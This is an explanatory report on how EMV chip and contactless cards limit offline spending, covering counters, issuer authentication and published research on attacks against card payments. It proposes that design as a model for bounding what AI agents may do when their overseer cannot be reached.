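# Offline Spending Limits on Contactless Cards as a Model for Limiting AI Agents

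## What does a payment card do when the bank cannot be asked?

A chip card is a small computer issued by a bank. When a customer pays in a shop, the card reader normally sends a request to the bank, which approves or declines it. If no answer from the bank is available, the chip can approve the purchase itself, but only within limits the bank has set on the number or total amount of such purchases. EMV (Europay, Mastercard and Visa), the technical standard for chip and contactless payments, sets out the rules for these offline approvals.

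Suppose a shop's internet connection fails, and a customer taps a card on the reader to pay for €20 of groceries. The customer is called the cardholder, and the reader is called the terminal. The acquirer is the bank or payment company that handles card payments for the shop. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card and keeps the account. A card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer and writes rules that both must follow.

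Each of these parties has part of the information needed for a sensible decision. The issuer has the balance and a list of cards that customers have reported stolen, but it has received no message about the groceries. The terminal has the price, the date and its own settings. The chip holds some secret keys, the limits that the issuer chose and a record of its use since it last had contact with the issuer, but not the balance. The network may have standing instructions from the issuer, but the terminal can't reach the network either while the line is broken.

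Whether a customer can tap a card offline depends a good deal on where the shop is. In Sweden the tap fails, and the customer has to insert the card and enter a PIN, according to *Offline payments*, a guide from the Riksbank, the Swedish central bank. In Britain the payments company Square accepts phone payments and chip-and-PIN during an outage but not contactless cards, according to its guide *Process Offline Payments*. *More is Less*, a security analysis of contactless payments by Pavlides, Clee and colleagues, reports that Square's American terminals do accept a tapped plastic card offline. Offline taps can also happen without an outage. The payment processor Adyen lets shops set an amount below which the terminal has the chip approve a tap "without first trying an online authorization", according to Adyen's *Offline payments* (2019).

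### Four responses to a silent issuer

The simplest response is to decline. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) require this in one common situation. If a purchase is small enough for offline approval but cannot go through offline, the terminal must try to go online, and if that also fails, the purchase must be declined. Under the EMV standard, an issuer can store instructions on the card for when a terminal needs to go online but cannot. If the issuer has left those instructions out, EMVCo's *EMV 4.4 Book 3* (2022), which sets out how card and terminal process a payment, requires the terminal to reject any purchase in which its checks have flagged a problem.

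If a card refuses every payment when it can't reach the bank, its offline limit is zero and no bank loses money, but the shop loses a sale and the customer goes home without food. In a country where few people carry cash, this is a minor problem for one evening but a serious one if it lasts a week, so the Riksbank worked from autumn 2024 to summer 2026 to get banks, networks and retailers to agree on something better. Since 1 July 2026, most adults with a card from a participating Swedish bank can buy food, medicines and fuel while data communications are down, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). The aim is to cover disruptions of up to seven days.

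In the Swedish scheme, the chip and the terminal approve the purchase between them. The terminal has a floor limit, and it seeks the issuer's approval for any purchase at or above that amount. The card has what the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) calls an "offline limit", which is the total the cardholder can spend over one or more purchases before the card must reach its issuer again. This report calls that total, or the equivalent cap on the number of payments, the offline allowance. Under EMVCo's standard, the terminal first requests an approval from the chip. The chip can then decline the purchase or require the terminal to go online, so it can be stricter than the terminal.

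According to the Riksbank memo, a purchase under the floor limit goes ahead at the issuer's risk, so the issuer bears the loss if the money turns out not to be there. That seems fair, since the issuer chose the allowance and put it on the card. Adyen, however, tells the shops it serves that they are "fully liable" for failed and disputed payments taken offline, with no exception for payments that the chip approved. Both can be true, because the Riksbank is describing network rules, which divide losses among banks, and Adyen is describing its terms for merchants, which can presumably pass a loss on to the shop. Even though the scheme is designed for the issuer to bear the loss, a particular shopkeeper would need to check the contract to know whether the shop is liable.

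Stand-in processing is used when a shop's request reaches the card network but the issuer's computers are down or slow. The network then answers in the issuer's place. This doesn't help a shop that has lost its own connection. Mastercard sends a request to its stand-in service, or to another substitute the issuer has named, once the issuer has missed the deadline for a reply. For chip cards, the service must also validate the code the chip produced. According to *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, an article in the Nilson Report, a trade newsletter, Visa has used stand-in processing for as long as its network has existed, to protect the reputation of the issuer and the card brand.

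The split between limit and loss is odd in this case. Under Mastercard's general rule the issuer is liable for every purchase that the stand-in service approves, so one would expect the issuer to have a free hand over how much to allow. It has a free hand in one direction only. Issuers must use the service for all their Mastercard cards, and they must set its limits at or above Mastercard's defaults. A nervous issuer can't turn the dial down to almost nothing and let its customers face declined cards whenever its systems go down. The network has an interest in cards that work, and it has written that interest into the rules while leaving the bill with the bank. (Mastercard varies the rule by region, and it reserves the right to decline stand-in requests itself if it detects fraud on a range of cards.)

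The merchant may still decide to sell the groceries. In a store-and-forward payment, the terminal saves the card details, the customer leaves with the goods, and the terminal sends the payment for approval once the connection returns. Adyen describes this as approval "without any verification". The issuer can still refuse the payment. Adyen says issuers eventually authorise 95% of these payments in some industries and several percentage points more in others. At the 95% rate, about one payment in twenty goes unpaid, at least on the first attempt.

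Merchants set the cap because they carry that risk. Adyen has shops choose a maximum amount per payment and a maximum number of stored payments per terminal. Stripe's *Collect card payments while offline*, a guide from another payment processor, suggests refusing further sales once the stored payments exceed a chosen total. Square also sets a time limit. Sellers in Britain using its Register or Terminal must reconnect and upload their stored payments within 24 hours of the first offline payment. Square warns that it will not supply contact details for customers whose payments fail, so sellers have little chance of recovering the money.

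When a shop has enabled both offline approval by the chip and store and forward, Adyen's terminals try the chip first and fall back on storing the payment. The terminal's record of a stored payment then carries the label "Failed go online offline declined", which suggests that a sale can go ahead even after the chip declines it. If so, the offline allowance limits what the issuer has agreed in advance to cover, but it doesn't stop a shop from accepting a payment at its own risk.

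### The no-PIN limit and the offline allowance

When a terminal refuses a tap and prompts for a PIN, the cause is usually the card's no-PIN limit, which restricts how much a person can spend by tapping before proving who they are. This limit is separate from the card's offline allowance. Pavlides and colleagues give British examples of no-PIN limits of £100 for a single tap and £200 for a series of taps.

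The no-PIN limit caps how much a thief can take with a dropped card, which the thief can tap without knowing the PIN. EMVCo says the purpose of cardholder verification, such as a PIN check, is to make sure that the person presenting the card is the one to whom the bank issued it. The offline allowance limits how long the card can be used without contacting the issuer, whoever is holding it. The standard gives a separate reason for regular online contact, which is that it protects against threats that "might be undetectable in an offline environment".

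The no-PIN limit and the offline allowance are separate, although both can be running totals on the same card. A €20 tap in a shop with a working connection may need no PIN, and the issuer approves it online, so it uses up some of the no-PIN limit and none of the offline allowance. A Swedish customer buying food during an outage enters a PIN for every purchase, which leaves little doubt about identity, but the chip still stops approving purchases once those made since its last online authorisation add up to the offline limit. Entering the correct PIN again does not help, because it does not show whether the customer has any money.

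The checks also happen in different places. On a plastic card in an offline terminal, the chip stores the PIN for comparison, so the identity check can take place entirely at the counter. A phone does the equivalent with a fingerprint or a face. Renewing the offline allowance, however, requires contact with the issuer, even if the cardholder passes every check at the counter.

### What a terminal can check without a connection

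A terminal with no connection can still tell a genuine card from a forgery. It uses public-key cryptography, in which a private key produces signatures and the matching public key can only check them. The terminal sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip uses its private key to sign that number along with data about the transaction, and the terminal checks the signature, as EMVCo's *EMV® Security* (2025) explains. Because the number is new each time, a signature recorded from an earlier transaction will fail the check.

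A forger could still generate a pair of keys and put them on a blank card. To prevent this, the card also carries a certificate, a statement signed by the issuer that vouches for the card's public key. The network vouches for the issuer's key in the same way. The terminal doesn't rely on the card for the network's public key, because it stores the payment networks' keys in advance, according to an EMV glossary from the North Carolina Office of the State Controller. It can use the network's key to check the issuer's key, then use the issuer's key to check the card's.

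The check also matters for the spending limits, because they are stored on the card, and limits kept on the spender's side are useful only if the other side can confirm who set them. EMVCo points out that a forged card could carry instructions to approve every purchase offline and never contact the issuer. It therefore strongly recommends that terminals have their own settings to go online when authentication is missing or fails, and to reject the purchase if they can't.

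The chip produces a further code, called the cryptogram in this report, which shows whether the card approved the payment, declined it or referred it to the bank. The chip computes the cryptogram with a secret key that it shares with the bank. The terminal doesn't have that key, so it can only store the cryptogram and pass it on later, which Pavlides and colleagues note may be days after the sale. The bank can't verify the cryptogram, look for signs of fraud or check that the account has enough money until then, when the customer may already have used the goods.

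A valid signature proves to an offline terminal that the issuer made this card and that the card is present now, but it doesn't show what has since changed in the issuer's records. The balance changes with every salary payment and direct debit, and the terminal has no access to those changes. It also can't check whether the bank has cancelled the card. If a customer reports a card stolen at noon and the bank cancels it at one o'clock, the chip will still produce a valid signature at five, because nothing on the chip has changed. Getting word of a cancellation to places that are out of contact is a hard problem, and card schemes have several partial answers to it. The terminal can check the card's expiry date offline, but only because the issuer fixed that date when it made the card.

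When a card approves a purchase offline, the bank can't know whether the account will cover it, so the approval is a small loan. Swedish banks therefore offer the offline function only to customers they would allow to overdraw. According to the Riksbank memo, customers who do not qualify for an overdraft get cards that work only online, and the largest such group is people under 18.

### The same problem without the card

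An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps. Like a card's chip that cannot reach the bank, an agent may be unable to reach its overseer, the person or organisation entitled to approve or stop an action. The overseer may be asleep or offline, or may have more requests waiting than anyone could read. The designers' options resemble those for card payments. They can have the agent stop whenever no answer comes, which is safe but sometimes makes the agent useless. They can also appoint a stand-in with instructions from the overseer, leave whoever deals with the agent to accept the risk, or grant the agent an allowance in advance, as the issuer does with the chip.

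The card version of that allowance has a fixed size, the spender cannot alter the count, and only the party that granted the allowance can renew it. Banks designed it for a device that does little besides sign payments, and for losses measured in euros. An AI agent can take many kinds of action, some of which have no price. Which parts of the card design still work when the spender is an AI agent?

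## How does the card count its spending, and when does it refuse?

The terminal and the card's chip both enforce the limit on offline spending. When a purchase might go through offline, the terminal runs its checks first and selects a provisional outcome. The chip then runs its own checks and either confirms that outcome or replaces it with a stricter one. EMVCo describes both stages in Book 3 of the EMV standard.

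The terminal's checks follow fixed rules, since any terminal has to work with any card. The standard leaves the chip's checks largely to the issuer, and a terminal can't detect whether the chip runs any. The Common Core Definitions, an optional part of Book 3, set a minimum for these checks. A card built to these definitions (a Common Core card) limits both the number and the total amount of its offline payments.

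### Floor limits and split purchases

The terminal checks the price, makes a random draw and counts recent payments. Each step can set a flag in the terminal's record of the transaction, and the terminal then determines how to respond to the flags.

In the price check, the terminal flags any purchase that reaches the floor limit. If the limit is €50, it flags a purchase of €50 but not one of €49.99. A customer with €80 of shopping could avoid the flag by making two payments of €40, so a terminal may log the card number and amount of each purchase it has recently approved. When the same card is used again, the terminal adds the logged €40 to the new €40 and flags the second purchase.

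The log offers only modest protection. The standard doesn't require one, and it allows the number of stored purchases to be "quite small". If the log holds several purchases by the same card, the terminal adds only the most recent. The log also leaves out purchases made at other terminals. A shop's terminal can easily judge the size of a single purchase, but tracking a card's total spending across shops requires a record kept on the card.

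### Random selection

Another weakness of floor limits is that a thief can learn one and stay below it. To make this riskier, the terminal randomly sends some purchases below the limit to the issuer, with larger ones more likely to be sent.

The card network supplies three settings for the draw. The first is a threshold, an amount somewhere below the floor limit. The second is a target percentage, which is the chance of selection for every purchase under the threshold. The third is a maximum percentage. Between the threshold and the floor limit, the chance climbs in a straight line from the target to the maximum, according to this formula:

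*chance for this purchase = target + (maximum − target) × (amount − threshold) ÷ (floor limit − threshold)*

Suppose the floor limit is €50, the threshold €20, the target 10% and the maximum 50%. A €12 purchase is under the threshold, so its chance of selection is 10%. A €35 purchase is halfway between €20 and €50, so its chance is halfway between 10% and 50%, or 10 + 40 × 15/30 = 30%. For a €45 purchase, the same formula gives about 43%.

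The terminal then draws a number from 1 to 99 and selects the purchase if the number is no higher than the percentage. (With 99 numbers in the draw instead of 100, a setting of 30 really gives a chance of 30 in 99, or 30.3%. A setting of 99 selects everything.)

Suppose someone makes five €35 purchases in five different shops with these settings. The shops must be different because two such purchases at one terminal total €70 and would be detected from a log. Each purchase escapes selection about 70% of the time, so the probability that all five escape is roughly 0.7⁵, or about one in six. Five €12 purchases would all escape 59% of the time.

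The draw catches runs of large purchases fairly well and runs of small ones poorly, and it sets no maximum on either. Ten €35 purchases in a row would all go unchecked about once in 37 attempts, which is rare for one thief but not for a bank with millions of cards.

Random selection is also of little use in an outage, when the terminal can select a purchase but can't send it. The purchase stays flagged, and unless the issuer's instructions on the card let it pass, the terminal refuses it because of a random number. The standard lets terminals that never go online skip random selection.

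### Counting payments

Enforcing a firm maximum requires a count of transactions. The chip numbers each transaction and stores the number of the last one that went online. The terminal subtracts that stored number from the current one to get the number of transactions since the card last had contact with its issuer.

The issuer can put two limits on this number. Past the lower limit, the terminal tries to go online, but may still accept the payment if it can't. Past the upper limit, it refuses the payment unless it can connect. Suppose the last online payment was number 40, the lower limit is 3 and the upper limit is 5.

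| Payment number | Payments since the last online one | If there is a connection | If there is no connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 to 43 | 1 to 3 | Can go through offline | Can go through offline |
| 44 | 4 | Goes online | Can go through offline |
| 45 | 5 | Goes online | Can go through offline |
| 46 | 6 | Goes online | Refused |

Payment 43 passes because the standard treats a count equal to the limit as within the limit. An upper limit of 5 therefore allows five offline payments, and the sixth needs the issuer's approval.

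Only the upper limit makes the card refuse a payment, but the lower one gives terminals extra chances to connect before that happens. If the card had a single limit of 5, it would first need a connection when its allowance ran out, and a customer in a basement shop with no signal would be refused. With a lower limit of 3, terminals start trying to connect two payments earlier. On an ordinary day the first attempt succeeds, the count starts again and the customer notices nothing.

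The terminal gets both numbers from the chip. If the chip doesn't supply them, or if it reports a number for the last online payment that is as high as the current one, the terminal treats the card as past both limits. It sets a separate flag for a card that has never been online, which lets an issuer require the card to go online before its first offline payment. But if either limit is missing from the card, the terminal skips the count.

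A card can still have its own counters in that case. A Common Core card must count the payments it approves offline, and it must decline any payment past the upper limit when the terminal can't get online. The issuer may allow one exception, for unattended machines that never go online, such as some parking meters. Spending can then exceed the limit, though presumably not by much, since few people spend large amounts at a parking meter.

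### Adding up amounts

A €2 coffee and a €49 tank of fuel each add one to the count, so with a floor limit of €50, five offline payments could total €10 or nearly €250. Common Core cards therefore also keep a running total of the money they have approved offline, again with a lower and an upper limit. The following example assumes a lower limit of €100, an upper limit of €150, no connection anywhere, and limits on the number of payments that are too high to matter.

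| Purchase | Total if the chip approves it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| €40 | €40 | Approved |
| €35 | €75 | Approved |
| €45 | €120 | Past the lower limit; the terminal tries to go online, fails, and the chip approves |
| €25 | €145 | As above |
| €20 | €165 | Past the upper limit; the chip declines |
| €5 | €150 | Past the lower limit only; the chip approves |

A refusal at the upper limit doesn't lock the card. The declined purchase adds nothing to the total, which stays at €145, so the card can still approve a €5 purchase.

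In this run the chip adds the new purchase to the total before comparing it with the limit. The standard doesn't specify that order, and an issuer could have the chip compare only the total it has already approved. The €20 purchase would then go through, because €145 is under the limit, and the card would stop at €165. With a floor limit of €50, the overshoot could be almost €50, a third of the upper limit. A bank needs to know which method its chips use to work out the most a card can spend.

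Under the definitions, a card must add every domestic payment it approves offline to at least one running total, and it must count any payment whose amount it doesn't add to a total. The count is probably meant for payments in foreign currency. A chip that adds up euros can't add a payment in kronor without an exchange rate, but it can still count the payment. Counting is a crude fallback, but it is the only one available for the many things an AI agent can do that have no price.

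### From flags to a proposal

By this point the terminal may have set several flags, such as "over the floor limit" or "past the lower limit". What happens next depends on the rules for each flag, which the issuer stores on the card and the acquirer stores in the terminal.

Each set of rules has three lists. A flag on the first means the terminal should refuse the purchase at once, and a flag on the second means it should go online. If it can't go online, a flag on the third list means it should refuse. The terminal reads the issuer's and the acquirer's lists one pair at a time, and a flag on either list in a pair triggers the action.

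In the earlier example, payment 44 exceeds the lower limit. The issuer has put the flag for this on its second list, so the terminal tries to go online. If it can't connect, it checks the third list, which doesn't include this flag, and proposes to approve the payment offline. Payment 46 also exceeds the upper limit. The issuer has put the flag for that on its third list, so if the terminal can't connect, it proposes a refusal.

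Because one list is enough, neither party can loosen the other's rules. This protects against the forged card that approves everything, which carries empty issuer lists. If the lists were missing, the terminal would apply strict defaults and send any flagged purchase online, but it treats an empty list as a valid instruction. The card's upper limit wouldn't help either, because the forger set that too.

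The acquirer's lists close this gap only if someone fills them in. The standard's default is lenient, treating a terminal's missing list as empty. To guard against forged cards, EMVCo recommends entries on the second and third lists for missing or failed card authentication. A forged card can't remove those entries because they are stored in the terminal.

### The chip's reply

The terminal proposes an outcome by requesting one of three cryptograms from the chip. A transaction certificate records an approval, an authorisation request cryptogram refers the payment to the issuer, and an application authentication cryptogram records a decline.

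The standard ranks these cryptograms from approval at the top to decline at the bottom. The chip may return the cryptogram that the terminal requested or a lower-ranked one.

| The terminal requests | The chip may return |
|---|---|
| Approval | Approval, referral or decline |
| Referral | Referral or decline |
| Decline | Decline |

If the chip returns a more permissive decision than the terminal requested, the standard treats it as an error and the terminal ends the transaction. The chip therefore can't approve a payment offline when the terminal has requested a referral, however much allowance is left.

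The arrangement suits the information each device has. Only the terminal has the floor limit and the result of the random draw. The chip has the running totals, which the terminal may be unable to read. Either device can use its own information to block an offline approval, so both must allow the payment.

After a referral, the terminal tries to reach the issuer. If it connects, it sends the cryptogram, receives a reply and asks the chip for a second and final cryptogram, which must be an approval or a decline. If it cannot connect, it consults the third pair of lists and may still request an approval. Payment 44 is approved offline in a basement only because the terminal makes this second request and the chip, whose count is still within the upper limit, accepts it.

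The chip processes at most two such requests in a transaction. If a terminal sends a third, the chip returns an error message and no cryptogram, so the terminal can't keep sending requests until the result changes.

A customer also can't avoid an online check by pulling the card out. If a Common Core card has requested contact with the issuer and the transaction never finishes, the chip records this. The next time the customer uses a terminal that can go online, the chip requires it to do so. At a terminal that can't, the issuer's settings determine whether the card may approve or must decline.

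With each cryptogram, the chip also sends a short report for the issuer. It shows which limits the card has exceeded, whether an earlier online payment was left unfinished, and whether an earlier reply failed its check. The issuer can't supervise the card while it is offline, but at the next contact it learns some of what happened. Even when the card declines a payment, the terminal may pass that cryptogram on as proof that the card was present.

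### Who can refill the allowance?

A spending cap does little if the spender can reset the counter to zero. Cards protect against this with issuer authentication, in which the chip checks that a reply came from the card's issuer.

The check uses the same secret key as the chip's own cryptograms. After the issuer verifies the referral cryptogram, it uses that key to produce its own cryptogram, which it sends with its reply. The terminal passes the issuer's cryptogram to the chip, which verifies it. The shop, the acquirer and any other intermediaries can relay the message, but without the key they can't create one that the chip will accept.

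On a Common Core card, the issuer also uses the authenticated reply to choose one of four options for what the chip does with its counts and totals. Suppose the card has an upper limit of €150 and an offline total of €120, and the customer now makes a €20 purchase that goes online.

| The issuer's instruction | Offline total afterwards | Left to spend offline |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the counters alone | €120 | €30 |
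| Reset them to zero | €0 | €150 |
| Set them to the upper limit | €150 | Nothing |
| Add this payment | €140 | €10 |

Resetting the counters to zero restores the full offline allowance and is the usual choice. Setting them to the upper limit uses up the whole allowance, so the bank can approve a grocery purchase for a customer whose account is nearly empty and, in the same message, block further offline spending. With the other two options, the bank can approve a purchase without restoring any of the allowance. Adding the payment to the counters is the stricter of these, because the online purchase then uses up allowance as if it had happened offline.

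An issuer might well want that strictness when the card network made the decision on its behalf through stand-in processing. The network's reply is marked as coming from a substitute, and the issuer can set in advance how the chip handles such replies. The chip can either follow the substitute's instruction about the counters or ignore it and apply whichever of the four options the issuer chose. A bank can thus let the network approve purchases without letting it refill the card's offline allowance.

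This separation depends on the substitute applying the mark honestly. Banks that use Visa's stand-in service share cryptographic keys with Visa, according to Oliver Wyman's *Open For Business*, a Visa-commissioned report on payment outages. If those keys let Visa write replies that the chip accepts, the chip can distinguish Visa's replies from the bank's only by the mark. That is probably good enough between a bank and a network with a contract, but it is a weaker guarantee than one that depends on who holds the key.

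#### Refills without proof

As the standard describes it, the terminal's count restarts after an online payment "with successful issuer authentication". But under the Common Core Definitions, an issuer may allow the chip to approve an online payment when the reply contains no authentication data or when the data fails the check. The issuer may also allow the chip to reset its counts and totals to zero in those cases.

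The standard doesn't give a reason for the option, but the likely one seems to be compatibility. A reply may lose its authentication data between the bank and the shop, or the bank may not have sent any. A chip that required the data would then decline a purchase the bank had just approved. Enough complaints about this would give an issuer a reason to choose a more lenient setting.

This setting gives up the evidence that the issuer took part. Without a valid reply from the issuer, the chip has only the terminal's response code to show that the payment went online. If that code is wrong, whether through a fault or tampering, the chip restores the full allowance even though the issuer hasn't checked the account. The upper limit then caps spending between reported contacts with the issuer, which is looser than a cap on spending between actual contacts. The setting keeps two of the three parts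 of the card design, the fixed allowance and the protected count, but the issuer no longer has sole control over the third, renewal.

An issuer can take a middle course, because the standard separates approving a payment from refilling the offline allowance. It can let the chip approve an online payment without authentication but still require authentication before any refill. The payment then goes through, and the counters stay unchanged. If authentication data is regularly missing, though, the card gradually uses up its allowance and never gets it back. It works normally for months because it can go online, then refuses every payment on the first day of an outage.

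#### Why a tap may not be enough

Contactless payments complicate the refill. An inserted card stays in the terminal until the transaction ends, so the issuer's reply can reach the chip. When customers tap, they usually take the card away before a reply can arrive. The issuer may approve the payment, but the approval doesn't reach the chip, so the chip can't reset its spending count.

Issuers can therefore use the counters to make customers insert their cards from time to time. Mastercard's 2015 *Contactless Toolkit for Issuers* says an issuer can require a contact transaction once the number or total value of contactless payments reaches a limit. While the card is online, the issuer can decide in its reply whether to reset the counters to zero.

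The same counters can also help against theft. A Mastercard security fact sheet (2015) describes them as a way to prevent "uncontrolled use of lost or stolen cards", and adds that a phone past its limit may require a PIN or a fingerprint instead. A customer who inserts the card and enters a PIN may therefore satisfy the no-PIN limit and renew the offline allowance at the same time.

### Changing the limits from a distance

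A refill restores an allowance of the same size. The issuer may want a different size because the customer has lost a job or turned 18, or because the central bank has asked for cards that work for a week without a connection. The issuer can replace the card or change the limits on the existing chip with an issuer script, a set of commands attached to its reply to an online payment.

The terminal must deliver these commands to the chip in order, even any it doesn't recognise. If the chip returns an error, the terminal stops and records that the script failed. A Common Core card also reports to the issuer how many protected commands it has carried out and whether one failed. The issuer can set the card to go online again after a failure, which gives the issuer another chance to deliver the change.

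Many cards already in use in Sweden had offline limits below the level agreed for the country's scheme for week-long disruptions, so the Riksbank memo asks issuers to raise them "either through scripting or by replacing the cards". Iceland's central bank is similarly enabling offline purchases of necessities up to 50,000 krónur per card, according to a summary by RegAlert (2026), a service that tracks regulation. Cards issued since 1 July 2026 have the function from the start. Holders of older cards must first make a payment with their PIN, presumably because the bank's reply carries the new settings to the chip.

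Many more cards will soon have an offline allowance. All new Mastercard cards in Europe are to support offline payments from February 2027, and all new or replacement terminals by May, according to a company spokeswoman cited in Südostschweiz's *Mastercard ermöglicht ab 2027 Kartenzahlung auch bei Netzausfällen* (2026). Customers will pay with chip and PIN, up to €200 per purchase, and each bank will set the limit. IT Finanzmagazin's *Bezahlen beim Stromausfall* (2026) also describes the offline function as a requirement for cards and terminals.

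The ability to control that function after the bank issues the card seems to be optional. Cryptomathic's *Mastering Offline Card Updates* says that from 2027, Mastercard recommends that issuers be able to update offline spending limits by script. Cryptomathic sells software for this, so it has good reason to stress the point, but it still calls this only a recommendation. A bank could presumably meet Mastercard's requirement with cards whose limits stay the same until the cards expire.

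Adjustable limits are useful because they let a bank start low. Cryptomathic describes issuing cards with low limits and preparing an increase in advance, which the system delivers once the customer has a good enough history. A bank with fixed limits has to guess, when it issues the card, how far it can trust the customer until the card expires.

Scripts also fail fairly easily. Not every card lets the issuer change every setting, and some terminals or connections don't support scripts properly. Cryptomathic's system keeps undelivered scripts and retries them at a later online payment, starting with the most important. A bank that decides to cut a customer's limit can't assume the limit has changed until the card confirms it.

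Even a script that works perfectly can't update the card until the card goes online. Suppose a bank lowers a card's upper limit from €150 to €50 while the card is offline with €30 on its counter. The card can still spend another €120 under the old limit. It must then go online to spend any more, and the bank can send the new limit at that point. The old upper limit therefore caps how much the customer can spend before the change arrives, but not how long the change takes. If the card sits in a drawer for two years, it can still spend the €120 afterwards, provided that it hasn't expired.

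## Why have the limits been bypassed?

In the published attacks on EMV cards, the limits have usually failed because they didn't cover certain payments, or because a terminal or bank relied on information that it couldn't check or didn't check. With some transport cards, spenders have changed the count itself, which is kept on a chip in their possession.

Researchers carried out most of these attacks on their own cards and terminals. Many bypass the no-PIN limit without affecting the offline allowance. Those attacks are little help in judging whether the chip's count can be trusted, but they show how a limit can fail while the count stays correct.

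### Payments in a foreign currency

In 2014, British cardholders could tap for up to £20 without a PIN. That year, Emms, Arief and colleagues reported in *Harvesting High Value Foreign Currency Transactions from EMV Contactless Credit Cards* that many British Visa credit cards would approve foreign-currency payments of up to €999,999.99, the largest amount the EMV standard can express, with no PIN and no contact with the bank.

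The same cards enforced their limits on payments in pounds. In the team's tests, Visa credit cards approved small payments until the total reached £85, and Visa debit cards until it reached £45. The offline allowance worked for every payment it covered, but it didn't cover payments in foreign currencies.

The bypass was possible because the standard didn't specify what should happen when the terminal's currency differed from the card's. The cryptogram protected the currency data, so nobody could alter it unnoticed, but Visa credit cards approved payments with mismatched currencies. Visa debit cards declined them. Mastercard cards requested online authorization for contactless payments in any currency, which left the decision to the bank. According to Emms and colleagues, Mastercard's system had the same underlying flaw, but this precaution kept it from causing harm.

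The researchers noticed the gap before they tried it on a card, while they were writing a formal model, which describes the payment rules in mathematical notation exact enough to support proofs. Such a model has to state what must be true before each step, and the proofs have to cover every case. The team could satisfy all the requirements when the card and the payment used the same currency, but when the currencies differed, they couldn't work out from the standard what the correct outcome was. Someone reading the standard's 2,392 pages could easily fail to notice that a rule was missing, but the team couldn't finish the model without it. A decade later, Pavlides and colleagues also spotted many of the weaknesses they report while writing their model, before any software had analysed it.

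Limiting the number of payments would not have prevented a large loss, because a card limited to five payments could still approve the first one at nearly a million euros. A count limits losses only if something else limits the size of each payment. In a shop, the terminal's floor limit does that. In this attack, the researchers' own device replaced the terminal, and an EMV card cannot check who is operating the terminal. The rule that both card and terminal must agree to an offline payment gives no protection when the thief controls one of them.

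A million-euro theft was unlikely. The researchers expected criminals to choose amounts between €100 and €200, which would fit within most balances and attract little attention. The researchers also did not test the final stage, in which a dishonest merchant collects the money through a real bank.

The 2014 paper proposed that cards should go online for foreign contactless payments or require the customer to insert the card and enter a PIN. Visa or its issuers evidently changed something, because the gap seems to have closed. When Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo tried to repeat the experiment in *The EMV Standard* (2020), every modern card they tested asked for a PIN for large payments in any currency. In *Inducing Authentication Failures to Bypass Credit Card PINs* (2023), Basin, Schaller and Toro-Pozo also think the attack no longer works, but because it used an older contactless mode that is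 now obsolete. That doesn't quite fit the 2014 paper, which describes using a newer mode.

### Checks that only the bank makes

An offline terminal can check a card's signature, but only the bank can check its cryptogram. The bank and the card network can't enforce their rules until the terminal reconnects, and by then the customer has left with the goods. When Pavlides and colleagues tested Square terminals with British software, they found several limits that depended on such rules. Different companies had separately added features to the standard, and these features interacted in ways that no company seems to have planned.

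Square allowed only phones to tap offline in Britain, and the terminal enforced this rule by checking for an unrelated feature that phones have and plastic cards lack. That feature was not tied to the card's signature, so the researchers were able to pass off a plastic card as a phone.

With Mastercard cards, this exposed a second weakness. Mastercard checked whether a phone had verified its owner, but only on its own systems, after the payment had left the shop. An offline terminal had no equivalent check, so it accepted payments above the no-PIN limit from a plastic card although nobody had entered a PIN. The payments failed only when the terminal reconnected. Mastercard's arrangement works well for online payments, which all pass through its network, and Square's would have worked if plastic cards had been unable to pass the first test, but the combination let a thief leave the shop with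 the goods.

Google had also added a feature to Google Pay that lets a locked phone pay at a ticket gate, so that passengers don't have to stop and unlock it. For Visa cards, the phone recognised a gate by a general setting that the EMV standard allows on any terminal that may go offline. Square's newer software, released after it fixed the problem with plastic cards, used that setting in ordinary shops, so a locked phone treated the shop's terminal as a ticket gate and paid. The banks and networks still accepted the payments once the terminal was back online, although the type of merchant should have shown them that it wasn't a transport company.

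#### The £25,000 payment

The most striking result was an offline payment of £25,000 with what the paper's abstract calls a cloned card. The clone could not produce a valid cryptogram, so the bank declined the payment as soon as it received it. The terminal could have rejected the payment much earlier, because an offline terminal can detect a forged signature, but Square's newer software wasn't checking the signature on these Visa payments.

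Part of the explanation may lie in the United States. The researchers learned that American Visa cards, unlike British and European ones, don't send a signature to terminals with this setting. A terminal that required a signature would therefore reject genuine American cards. Square told the team that American business rules and departures from the standard might be causing the problem.

The card's offline allowance played no part in this because there was no genuine chip to enforce it. The only limit still working was the one the merchant sets on the terminal. It can be as high as £25,000, but the default would have capped the payment at £100. A second limit, kept on a different device by a different party, can still contain the loss when the first fails completely.

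The team couldn't carry out its phone attacks with Mastercard. A terminal has to process a Mastercard signature to extract the cryptogram, which it needs to claim the money. Visa's signature and cryptogram arrive separately, so software that ignores the signature can still submit a payment that looks complete. Mastercard's design is safer because a programmer can't leave out the check by accident.

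#### What Square fixed

Square stopped accepting offline contactless payments in Britain while it worked on the first group of problems, and fixed them between October 2023 and February 2024. It adopted the researchers' recommendation that its terminals identify phones from the card's certificate, which the issuer has signed, and paid them a $5,000 reward. The researchers reported the missing signature check in May 2024. Square hadn't fixed it when the paper came out in 2025, and said it did not believe the later findings "represent an increased risk to sellers and buyers".

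The other companies did less. Mastercard wanted Square to fix the weakness, although the researchers thought it could affect every offline terminal. Visa held off on one fix because the British rule requiring customers to insert a card before entering a PIN was about to change. Google hadn't replied.

#### A valid card with a worthless cryptogram

A merchant can lose money even when the terminal checks the signature. Basin and colleagues showed in 2020 that on Visa cards and older Mastercard cards, the signature used for offline contactless payments doesn't cover the cryptogram, so the terminal can confirm that the card is genuine and still store a cryptogram that the bank will reject. They found this by analysing the standard and didn't try it in a shop, because it would have cheated the merchant.

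Earlier formal models could not have revealed the problem because they represented the terminal and the bank as a single party, which implied that the terminal could verify everything the bank could.

### Unprotected information about the cardholder

For a payment above the no-PIN limit, the cardholder must be verified. If the customer is using a phone, the phone does this and sends the terminal a message confirming it. The 2020 study found that on Visa contactless payments, nothing protected this message from alteration on its way to the terminal. An attacker could therefore make a plastic card look like a phone that had verified its owner, and the terminal would not ask for a PIN. The researchers tested this in real shops with their own cards, including one payment of about $190.

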